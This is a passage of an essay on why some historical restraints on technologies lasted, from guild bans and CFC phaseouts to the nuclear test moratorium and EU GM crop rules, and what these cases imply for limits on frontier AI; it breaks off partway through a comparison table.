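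In the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960, employers promised about $29 million over five and a half years for early retirement, lump sums for retiring men and a guarantee of weekly earnings if machines reduced the work. They also promised not to lay off fully registered longshoremen. In return, they could introduce machines and drop many of the old rules. Casual workers and partially registered men did not get the guarantee. Cargo then grew so quickly, partly because of the Vietnam War, that the registered men had plenty of work for several years.

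New York's newspaper printers got the most generous terms. Their union could stop the presses, and did for 114 days in 1962–63. It also enforced a practice called "bogus," in which printers reset advertisements that had arrived ready to print and then threw the new type away. In 1974 *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* guaranteed about 1,800 printers jobs until they retired, and in return the printers let the publishers automate freely. The *Times* set its last pages in hot metal in July 1978. Because the publishers did not have to replace printers who left, the local union shrank with every retirement. The national printers' union, founded in 1852, merged into the Communications Workers of America in the 1980s.

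Such bargains are possible because a machine often saves an employer more than it costs the workers. Suppose automation would save a newspaper $50 million, while dismissal would cost its printers $30 million in lost wages. If the printers can block the machine, any payment between those figures leaves both sides better off than blocking it would. Young people who might have become printers also lose, but they can't vote on the contract because they don't belong to the union. A guarantee for current members can therefore win a union's consent even if the occupation disappears, and it gives those members no reason to oppose the machine again later.

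The unions were also bargaining over the use of machines in their own workplaces. The printers could stop a newspaper from using a computer, but they could not stop anyone from building a better one and had no particular reason to try. The same tactic could affect an AI company only if the people with the grievance worked there or supplied something it needed.

Buying out everyone whom AI might displace would be harder than buying out the longshoremen, who could bargain with one employers' association that would gain directly from the machines. The gains from AI would be spread among developers and thousands of employers in different industries, so a general settlement would probably need a government to collect and distribute the money. But opponents of restraint could instead make separate offers to the few groups strong enough to cause trouble.

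### When guilds blocked inventions and when they used them

Europe's craft guilds offer a much longer record. A guild was an association of masters with the legal right to decide who could practice a trade in a town and often how they did it. The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie collected thousands of observations of guild activity across several centuries for *The European Guilds* (2019). In her account, masters tended to accept an invention that raised their own profits and to oppose one that helped outsiders compete or reduced the value of their skills. Governments enforced the guilds' privileges in return for taxes, fees and loans, while customers paid higher prices.

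The ribbon loom let one worker weave a dozen or more ribbons at once. The Holy Roman Emperor banned it in 1685 after ribbon makers protested, a later emperor renewed the ban in 1719, and Saxony did not openly permit the loom until 1765. Weavers in the Netherlands and Basel used it in the meantime, so the ban lasted 80 years in one territory without keeping the loom out of Europe.

Historians disagree about how much harm guilds did. S. R. Epstein defended them as a way to train apprentices and spread technical knowledge, and thought their resistance to inventions often failed. But he too expected guilds to prefer inventions that saved capital or made skill more valuable over those that replaced labor.

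Competition between towns also affected what a guild could gain by resisting. *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* (2020), by the economists Klaus Desmet, Avner Greif and Stephen Parente, models guilds that can each block a new technology in their own territory. Blocking protects members' earnings when the next town is too far away for customers to shop there. But if a nearby town adopts the technology, customers buy its cheaper goods and the guild's members lose their income anyway, so the guild does better to accept the technology. When fitted to historical data on competition between towns, the model predicted roughly when England and China industrialized.

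### How frontier AI compares

Gasoline was an ideal market for such bans because a driver in the middle of New Jersey can't use a pump in Pennsylvania. Frontier AI is nearly the opposite, because users can reach a model over the internet from almost anywhere, and a country that stops training models gives customers and military advantages to those that continue. A single government restraining AI would be in a position much more like the ribbon makers'. An agreement between the United States and China would remove much of the competition, at least while both complied and few others could build frontier models.

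Violations of the older rules were also visible. Quebec defined forbidden margarine by its reading on a color scale, and anyone can see whether a driver is pumping gas. Regulators can't see a model's dangerous abilities in this way, but they can see large data centers and the few factories that make advanced chips. They could therefore define limits on AI by computing power, although better algorithms would weaken those limits, much as naturally yellow oils weakened the tax on dyed margarine.

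It is less clear how the losses to the public compare. Under a limit on frontier models, people would keep the AI they already use and might hardly notice the lack of a better model they had never tried, much like a few extra cents on a gallon of gas. But if stronger models would have cured diseases or greatly raised incomes, each person could lose a great deal, and AI companies would have every reason to advertise that loss. The companies would also lose a lot themselves. Supporters of AI limits face some of the world's richest companies, while Reingold's rivals had to defeat one small station owner.

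The dairy farmers and station owners could also get what they wanted from restrictions in their own state alone. New Jersey's stations lost nothing when drivers in Ohio began to pump their own gas, and Wisconsin's dairy farmers could keep yellow margarine out of local shops after most other states had lifted their restrictions. The danger from a frontier model does not depend on where it is trained, so limits that survived in only one state or country would do little to prevent that danger.

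## When have a technology's makers and owners upheld limits on it?

Dairy farmers and gas station owners wanted limits on a competitor's product. Companies and governments less often support limits on something they already make or own, but they have supported some long-lasting ones. They did so mainly because they had a substitute to sell, had a lead over rivals that the limit would protect, or were paid to comply.

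### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are nonflammable chemicals of low toxicity that companies once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. DuPont, the largest producer, had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light.

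DuPont spent the next twelve years resisting regulation. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, while a spokesman warned that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). The United States still banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. European firms kept selling CFCs for spray cans, and American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market and faced idle factories and low prices. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organize a trade association to fight them.

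In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year, two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. One of them also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it supported international limits, and a year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production by the end of the 1990s. DuPont had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, but it preferred a fairly weak treaty to a stricter American law because the treaty would also bind its competitors.

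In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was already thinning over the Northern Hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

### Was it profit, science or regulation?

DuPont's officials said they had followed the science. One told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. *Du Pont*, a critical account by Greenpeace, argues that the chemical industry had always planned to control the market for replacements.

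DuPont had good commercial reasons to switch. CFCs had become a cheap commodity, while DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. It also expected few competitors, because the substitutes were difficult to make. At five times the price, sales at 40 percent of the old volume would still bring in twice the revenue. Buyers could tolerate such prices because the chemicals were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

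The timing also depended on regulation. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) reports that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. The company dropped the work in the early 1980s, when scientists lowered their estimates of ozone loss and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules. No customer would pay several times more for a substitute while CFCs were on sale, so substitutes could make money only if governments took CFCs off the market.

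The treaty prompted much of the work on substitutes, which is evidence against accounts that the industry supported it because it had already solved the technical problem. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 likely substitutes, and compared the change after 1987 with the change for similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. It estimates that the treaty raised the number of patents by about 400 percent and articles by about 500 percent. A second method, with a more closely matched comparison group, gave increases of about 135 and 180 percent.

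Dugoua found that patenting rose gradually after governments signed the treaty. If firms had been hiding finished inventions, they would probably have rushed to patent them immediately. Chemists had known of the molecules for decades, but firms still had to test them for toxicity and adapt them to thousands of products. Patent counts don't show what DuPont's managers privately expected to earn, but the gradual rise makes it unlikely that firms had finished the hard work before the treaty.

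The most plausible account combines all three causes. The science made regulation likely, regulation made substitutes profitable, and the prospect of profit shaped which regulation DuPont would support. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that science, politics and economic incentives were all necessary. They call the alliance one of "the green and the greedy." It is much like Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers, except that industry joined only after the environmentalists had begun to win.

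### How the ozone rules grew stricter

Once CFC producers had begun to invest in substitutes, they had a reason to want the rules to last. DuPont spent over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. Competitors pooled their toxicity tests. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1991 DuPont executives urged the EPA to speed up the phaseout. Coate and Morris's model predicts this behavior from a firm that has already paid to adapt to a rule.

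DuPont's support had a limit, though. Some of its replacements, HCFCs, also damaged the ozone layer, but less than CFCs did. DuPont hoped to meet up to 40 percent of future demand with them and told Congress that they were indispensable. Congress restricted them anyway in 1990 and taxed the windfall profits from the remaining CFCs. Meanwhile, electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards without buying any of DuPont's substitutes.

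Competition helped with the next round of tightening. Britain's ICI had moved more decisively than DuPont into HFCs, which contain no chlorine. According to Falkner, this difference in strategy helps explain why most European governments came to favor stricter limits on HCFCs than the United States did. A producer that is ahead in making the next substitute has a reason to want limits on the last one. (HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.)

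Each new substitute made CFCs cheaper to give up, so technical progress made the ozone rules easier to tighten. Progress in AI algorithms, by contrast, makes a training compute threshold harder to tighten.

### Paying poorer countries and penalizing outsiders

The producers' support could not have protected the ozone layer if factories in other countries had taken over their sales. Industrialized countries used more than 80 percent of the world's CFCs, but consumption was growing quickly in poorer countries, whose governments objected to paying for a problem they had not caused. In 1990 the richer countries set up a fund to help poorer ones comply and promised them easier access to the new technology. But the richer countries refused to make licensing compulsory, which protected DuPont and the other large producers.

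The treaty also barred members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside it, and members threatened to stop importing goods made with CFCs. Each new member therefore made it more costly for the remaining countries to stay out. Dugoua argues that these measures made the agreement economically binding, and CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80 percent within a decade. The trade measures reinforced the fund, because a government that refused its money could not expect to profit much from selling CFCs abroad.

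### Why the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons

The United States set off 1,054 nuclear explosions between 1945 and 1992 and has set off none since. In 1992 Congress passed a temporary moratorium on underground tests. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) quotes the law, which prohibited American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which ended the legal prohibition, but presidents of both parties continued the moratorium as policy.

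Makers and owners of nuclear weapons have upheld limits on testing without a treaty banning all tests in force. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, well short of the two-thirds needed for approval. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have never done so, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

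The weapons laboratories could have been formidable opponents of a test ban, since testing was central to their work. In 1993 the Clinton administration gave them a different task, called Stockpile Stewardship, of keeping the arsenal reliable without nuclear explosions. Scientists at the laboratories simulate weapons on computers and conduct subcritical experiments, which can involve plutonium but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. For fiscal year 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, requested $4.2 billion for the research account that includes much of this work, $1.1 billion more than it requested the year before.

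Stewardship also changed who has to make the case for a test. Since 2002 the law has required the directors of the three laboratories and the commander of the nuclear forces to assess the weapons every year. These officials are the people best placed to demand a nuclear test, and they report on an arsenal that they maintain without one. In 2024 the head of the NNSA said there were "no technical reasons" to test.

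Stewardship made the moratorium tolerable to the laboratories, the institutions it affected most, but this money does not give them a strong reason to defend it. If a president resumed testing, they would probably keep most of their computers and experiments, and might receive more money for the tests.

The government has a more lasting reason to uphold the moratorium, because it protects the American lead. The United States has conducted more tests than any other country and has better computers for using the results. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, has argued that renewed American testing would free Russia and China to test too, and that they would learn more from it than the United States would. *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) reported that other specialists agreed.

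### The testing moratorium since October 2025

In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Officials then gave different explanations of what he meant. A few days later the energy secretary said "these are not nuclear explosions," according to the Hoover Institution. In a February 2026 speech, the under secretary of state for arms control said the president had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that violated those countries' own moratoriums (quoted in Schneider, 2026, *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*). Later that month another official said the United States was ready to match alleged low-yield tests by both countries (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*).

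American officials accuse China of conducting a nuclear test in 2020 and muffling its seismic signal. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed the accusations against China and Russia. It also says that the president had threatened to resume American testing but had not done so. On September 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced that it had set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. The Russian state outlet RT (2026) reported the same month that Moscow still observed its moratorium and considered Trump's order a direct threat to it.

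The argument that the moratorium protects America's lead depends on rivals complying. If Russia and China are secretly learning from small explosions, the moratorium lets them catch up, and American officials who care about the lead have a reason to abandon it. Very small tests are hard to detect, so these officials can conclude that rivals are cheating without clear proof.

Local politicians have so far been among the moratorium's more active defenders. Five senators from Nevada, New Mexico and Arizona introduced a bill that would require congressional approval for any explosive nuclear test, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Nevada has the old test site, and New Mexico has two of the three weapons laboratories. The president can currently order a test without a new law, though preparing the test is supposed to take two to three years.

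### The superpowers and the spread of nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) reports that only ten countries have ever built their own, and that one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. Dozens of other countries had the ability to build them. The main agreement discouraging them is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. It recognizes five nuclear powers and prohibits its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons.

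In the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union began sharing civilian nuclear technology with their allies, as *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Colgan and Miller, 2019) explains. Although the Cold War was at its height, they then worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian facilities to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

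*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) compares the regime to a cartel, in which dominant firms cooperate to keep others out of a market. New arsenals had disrupted both superpowers' alliances, because an ally with its own bomb was harder to control. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb, even while they competed with each other. They needed to cooperate because a state under pressure from one superpower could otherwise turn to the other for protection.

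However, coercion takes so many resources that even two superpowers could not have forced a hundred countries to comply. Coe and Vaynman argue that most countries had to join willingly, in return for benefits, so that the superpowers could concentrate on coercing the few that would not. Their evidence includes the treaty's negotiation and data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

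Not all historians accept this account of the motive. In a discussion published by ISSF, a forum on international security, the historian Leopoldo Nuti gave more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the mutual vulnerability that followed once the Soviet Union caught up with the United States. These motives are compatible with collusion, but they were specific to that period. If fear of West Germany was a large part of the motive, two other powers with a similar lead might not cooperate in the same way.

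### What the other countries received

Countries that gave up nuclear weapons got several things in return. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* describes how American allies such as Japan relied on the United States for protection, so they had less need for nuclear weapons of their own. Countries that accepted inspections could buy nuclear fuel and reactors, and the nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons against members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had none. The treaty also obliges the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, which they have not achieved.

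For many governments, having their neighbors give up the bomb too was probably worth more than getting a reactor. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier models the spread of nuclear weapons as many separate prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals. Both rivals are better off if neither has a bomb, but each is tempted to build one whatever the other does. Verdier shows how the superpowers could combine a general treaty with separate threats and bribes for particular countries.

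The United States used different methods to limit nuclear weapons in different countries. Bell and colleagues (2023) note that it coerced or persuaded West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to abandon nuclear programs. With Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, it settled for deals to keep their arsenals out of public view. It upheld the rule only where doing so served its other interests.

By 2026 the enforcers were cooperating poorly. New START, the last treaty limiting the deployed nuclear warheads of the United States and Russia, expired in February. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns of a three-way arms race that would also weaken the rules for everyone else. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran, members of Iran's parliament introduced a bill on leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control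 Association, although the government also submitted papers for the treaty's review conference that spring. The United States and China were still looking for ways to cooperate. In October, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was seeking to exchange visits to nuclear sites with China.

### The chemical industry and chemical weapons

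The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Many ordinary products, including some pesticides and plastics, are made with chemicals that can also be used in weapons, so the treaty requires private companies to report on these chemicals and admit inspectors. The American chemical industry nevertheless helped design the inspections and lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26.

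The companies made their money from ordinary chemicals, so a ban would do them little harm. They stood to lose more if the United States stayed out of the treaty, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that do not join. The industry's trade association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports. By helping to write the inspection rules, the companies could also protect their trade secrets. Complying meant some paperwork and occasional visits from inspectors, and in return they kept their access to foreign markets.

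### What the owners did not have to give up

None of these restraints required the owners to give up their main source of growth. DuPont made only about 2 percent of its profits from CFCs, and it expected to earn more from the replacements. The nuclear powers kept their weapons and could go on improving them, and the American laboratories received new work. Chemical companies kept all their civilian products. Countries without the bomb gave up a military option that many had never seriously pursued, and they kept access to nuclear energy.

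Owners of frontier AI would have to give up much more under a restraint. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic exist largely to develop stronger models, and their investors have paid for the growth they expect those models to bring. DuPont's substitutes sold for several times the price of CFCs, but the AI companies' obvious substitute is the weaker models they already sell, which earn less per use than their best ones. The United States and China might agree to keep other countries from building frontier models, but that agreement could leave both free to keep building their own. Paying the companies to stop would also cost far more than the ozone fund, because the payment would have to compete with the profits they expect from the next generation of AI.

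## Which restraints were kept by campaigners and moral communities?

Some long-lasting restraints have had defenders who earned little or nothing from them. Such defenders are hard to buy off, but also hard to keep organized once the original alarm fades. Where their restraints lasted, usually either the defenders had built or joined a permanent institution, or hardly anyone wanted the technology.

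### Nuclear power in Germany

In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in southwestern Germany, and protests spread to other sites. Activists from the anti-nuclear, environmental and peace movements founded the Green Party in 1980 and won seats in the federal parliament in 1983. The Social Democrats turned against nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. When the two parties formed a government in 1998, they negotiated a phaseout with the electricity companies. The resulting law of 2002 banned new commercial reactors and let each existing one produce a fixed amount of electricity, based on a lifetime of about 32 years, before closing.

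A party is better suited to keeping a restraint in place than a protest movement, because it has staff, seats and, in Germany, public money that depends partly on its votes. People also support the Greens because of climate change or civil rights, or because they want a career in politics, so the anti-nuclear cause still had an organization to support it when reactors were not in the news. Olson's associations of doctors and farmers paid for lobbying in much the same way, as a by-product of other activities.

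The phaseout was still vulnerable once the Greens left government. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's center-right coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, which was expected to bring their owners about €73 billion in extra profits. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, large protests broke out across Germany, and Merkel suspended the extension within days. Later that month the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg, a conservative stronghold, to lead a state government for the first time. In June the federal parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The accident caused the public alarm, but that alarm was a greater threat to Merkel's party because voters could turn to an anti-nuclear party.

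After Russia cut its gas supplies, the government let the last three reactors run until April 15, 2023. By then public opinion had changed, and in a poll that month 59 percent of Germans thought the closure was wrong. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has since called the phaseout a serious strategic mistake, but no reactor has restarted.

One reason is that the companies that once fought the phaseout no longer want to reverse it. In 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion for their losses. They had already paid about €24 billion into a public fund that took over responsibility for storing their waste, and they are now dismantling the reactors. The cooling towers at Gundremmingen, in Bavaria, were demolished in October 2025. Sunk investment can protect a restraint, as in Coate and Morris's model, and here the former opponents made the investment. A ban on training frontier models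 would not have this protection if companies kept their chips and researchers, because they could resume training soon after repeal.

### How campaigners stopped genetically modified crops

Harrison's *Go Mobilize? Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI* (2023) examines how European activists defeated the makers of genetically modified (GM) crops. Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, spent 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveyed six expert historians.

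GM crops arrived in Europe in March 1996, just as mad cow disease was becoming a scandal. Scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep the following February. Neither event involved GM food, but newspapers became more hostile to it, and activists were ready to take advantage. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain.

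In 1997 many governments banned GM crops that the European Union (EU) had approved. Friends of the Earth campaigned against supermarkets that sold GM food. The British chain Iceland gave it up in March 1998, and other major chains followed by the spring of 1999. In June 1999, five countries refused to approve any new GM crops, which began an unofficial moratorium that lasted several years. Activists also destroyed test fields, which made trials more expensive. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

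Harrison gives much of the credit to decentralization. National governments could set their own rules, and several included Greens or other politicians who sympathized with the protesters. As national rules diverged, companies came to prefer a single European standard, even a strict one. Harrison rejects the theory that environmentalists won because they allied with protectionists. Farmers joined consumer and religious groups in the coalition, but not only for money.

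The study gives less reason for hope about using the same methods against AI. AI has so many uses that a boycott would be hard to organize, and its developers were not relying on short-term profits. If one American state restricted training, companies could move to another. Harrison's largest concern in 2023 was that protesters had no allied party in power to support a pause. Germany's anti-nuclear movement took more than twenty years to get an allied party into the federal government.

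### Who kept Europe's crop rules in force

Businesses with money at stake gradually came to support the rules. Organic farmers could not use GM crops, and other producers built brands around avoiding them. TVC News reported that 376 companies, including the supermarket groups REWE and Spar Austria, signed an open letter calling for labels on gene-edited food. From 2015 EU members could ban the cultivation of an approved GM crop without proving it was dangerous, and 17 of the 28 did so across their whole territory. Managing IP's *EU regulation on plants from new genomic techniques* notes that only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize from 1998, was approved for commercial cultivation.

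Gene editing eventually weakened the restraint. Older GM crops typically contain DNA from another species, which laboratories can detect, but tools such as CRISPR can make small changes that look like natural mutations. Campaigners won a ruling in 2018 that put gene-edited plants under the GM rules. CHEManager's *ECJ Gene Editing Ruling Stirs Criticism* (2018) reports that nine organizations, including a French farmers' union, brought the case. But inspectors had no reliable way to tell whether a breeder had edited a plant.

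On June 17, 2026, the European Parliament approved a law that exempts many of these plants. The exemption covers plants with limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). Plants with more extensive changes still need a risk assessment, authorization and labels, as do plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide. Testbiotech, a group critical of genetic engineering, estimates that the law frees about 90 percent of gene-edited plants from crucial requirements. Most of the law's provisions apply from July 2028 (Shaw, 2026).

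The restraint nearly survived. The law needed approval from a majority of EU governments representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs NTGs* reports that 18 of the 27 countries, representing 66.59 percent, voted in favor in April. The law would have failed if a supporting country the size of Sweden had abstained. The Council of the EU (2026) recorded six countries against, including Austria and Hungary, and three abstentions, including Germany.

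When the EU exempted some gene-edited plants from its GMO rules, organic farmers kept more of their protection than consumers did. Organic producers still may not use gene-edited plants, and seed bags must carry a label so that farmers can avoid these plants. The organic association IFOAM claimed credit for both safeguards in a statement collected in GMWatch's *More reactions to EU deregulation of new GMOs* (2026). Consumers lost mandatory labels on food made from the exempted plants. VLOG's *New EU rules* (2026) explains that they will have to look for organic or "Ohne Gentechnik" (non-GMO) seals instead. Governments also lost the right to ban cultivation of the exempted plants, according to GMWatch. The organic movement had opposed the whole law, but the use limit it saved protected its own market.

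Other farmers and food companies wanted looser rules. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports that Copa and Cogeca, which represent farmers and agricultural cooperatives, welcomed the law. A coalition of 30 food and farming organizations also welcomed it in FoodDrinkEurope's *European agri-food coalition welcomes adoption of NGT Regulation* (2026).

Public opinion gave the old rules less protection than the polls suggest. The campaign group Save Our Seeds claims that more than 90 percent of people want labels and safety tests for the new plants. But *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (Molitorisová and Hubar-Kołodziejczyk, 2026) cites an EU survey in which very few consumers were afraid of GM food, and notes that Europeans almost never encounter it in shops. These findings can both be true, since someone may want a label when a pollster asks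 and otherwise never think about it. The campaign against GM food had succeeded in removing the products that once made people angry. On the day before the vote, about 200 people demonstrated outside the Parliament.

The remaining defenders have gone to court. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports two cases, one brought by the Slovak government and the other by a German organic breeding association and other plaintiffs. The consumer group SAFE (2026) says that Slovakia relies on the 2018 ruling. That argument looks weak by itself, because the court was interpreting a law that legislators have since changed. The Austrian organic association BIO AUSTRIA (2026) objects that the new rules violate the precautionary principle. Judges may find this objection harder to dismiss, because the principle is in the EU's treaties.

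### Human cloning and heritable genome editing

After scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep, many governments moved to ban human cloning. The United States never passed a federal ban, although almost everyone in the debate opposed cloning babies. The House approved a ban in 2001 and 2003, but it also covered cloning embryos for medical research. Religious conservatives would not accept a bill that allowed this research, many scientists and patient groups opposed any bill that stopped it, and the Senate passed neither kind. There is still no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a baby. The procedure would be dangerous and few people want it, so the lack of a federal ban has made little difference.

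Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. It could attract more customers than cloning, because parents might use it to prevent disease or choose traits. At least 70 countries prohibit it. In the United States, the main barrier is a rider, a clause that Congress has attached to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) annual budget since December 2015. Anyone who wants to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo must first apply to the FDA, but the rider forbids the agency to acknowledge the application, which legally counts as never received.

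Congress renewed the rider in each of the next ten budgets, through fiscal year 2026. A House subcommittee left it out in 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks. The rider is part of a long spending bill that Congress has to pass, so an opponent must publicly ask to remove it and risk appearing to support genetically engineered babies. This makes renewal the default, even though the rider expires every year. But ten renewals do not prove that the rider is secure, because a clause that faced a real risk of defeat every year could still last that long.

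Churches and anti-abortion groups defend these limits because they consider it wrong to create and destroy embryos. They already have members, money and lobbyists for other purposes, so monitoring a small clause every year takes little extra work.

Scientists have also defended limits on heritable editing. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In May 2025 three organizations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members include researchers and companies that treat patients without making heritable changes. A scandal over edited babies could damage their field, so they have a financial reason to support the limit as well as a moral one.

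By late 2025 the restraint had its first well-funded challengers. The American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, with backing from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase. It says it will establish whether the method is safe before anyone attempts a pregnancy. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, wants to correct disease-causing mutations in embryos. The rider does not stop privately funded laboratory research, and a company could attempt a pregnancy in a country with looser rules. Almost nobody used to contest the restraint, but such companies may become an industry that opposes it.

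### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had military jets make more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. By the end, about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the booms. In 1967 the physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which campaigned against a planned American supersonic airliner. Congress ended funding for the plane in 1971, and in 1973 the FAA banned civilian supersonic flight over land.

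The ban lasted 52 years with hardly any organized defense. Shurcliff's league had disappeared long before anyone seriously challenged the rule. The only supersonic airliner to serve the United States was the British-French Concorde, which flew at full speed over the Atlantic until 2003. American manufacturers had no such plane to sell, so they had little reason to lobby against the ban.

That changed when the American company Boom Supersonic began developing an airliner and took orders from United and American Airlines. In January 2025 its test plane broke the sound barrier without an audible boom on the ground, which is possible because at a suitable height and speed the atmosphere can bend the shock wave upward before it reaches people. In June President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and replace it with noise limits.

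Inattention had protected the ban only while nobody wanted to break it. The rule also fit its purpose poorly, because people objected to noise and the FAA had prohibited speed. Once a plane could exceed the speed limit quietly, the original campaigners' best argument no longer supported the rule. A training compute threshold has a similar weakness, because it limits computation while its supporters worry about what models can do.

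### Why lists of successful restraints mislead

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has compiled about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a promising technology. His *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes a few dozen. Governments considered or began 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs, most of which ended without a bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons designed to spread radioactive dust. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

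Maas argues that cases of restraint are easy to overlook. People forget weapons that countries planned but never built. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even if its developers stopped because of danger, public pressure or a treaty. The true number of restraints may therefore be higher than any list suggests.

A list of lasting restraints is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out those that failed and includes many technologies that nobody wanted very much. Suppose people tried to restrain 100 technologies. Twenty had little demand, and 18 of those restraints lasted. The other 80 had strong demand, and only eight of those restraints lasted. A list of successes would have 26 entries, more than two-thirds of them for technologies with little demand. Readers could not tell from it that only 10 percent of the restraints on technologies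 in strong demand had lasted.

Some restraints failed. In 1139 a church council condemned using crossbows against Christians, but Christian armies kept using them. In 1899 governments agreed at The Hague not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Several great powers declined to renew it in 1907, and within a decade they were bombing one another's cities from the air.

The two biases do not cancel out. Maas may be right that restraint is more common than people think, but that is little evidence of how often it works against a rich industry with eager customers. In many of the essay's cases, a government dropped its own project, which does not require an interest group to defend the decision for decades. Maas does not present these cases as a blueprint for AI. Past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing in the meantime, when one institution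 controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Maas judged in 2022 that these conditions were weak or absent for AI.

### The historical cases compared

Most of the cases below were included because they lasted, so they have the same selection problem. Comparing them can show what successful restraints had in common, but not how often restraint succeeds.

| Restraint | Duration | Who gained | Who enforced it | What ended or threatens it |
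|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal taxes on margarine | 1886–1950 | Dairy farmers | Federal tax officials | Soybean and cotton growers; consumers used to margarine |
| Quebec's limits on margarine | 1949–2008 | Dairy farmers | Provincial inspectors | Alberta's trade complaint |
| New Jersey's ban on self-service gas | 1949–present | Station owners at first; later, drivers who like full service | State government | Station owners who now want a choice |
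| Oregon's ban on self-service gas | 1951–2023 | Station owners; drivers who like full service | State government | Rural exemptions; too few attendants |
| Ban on the ribbon loom in Saxony | 1685–1765 | Ribbon makers | Imperial and local authorities | Competitors who used the loom elsewhere |
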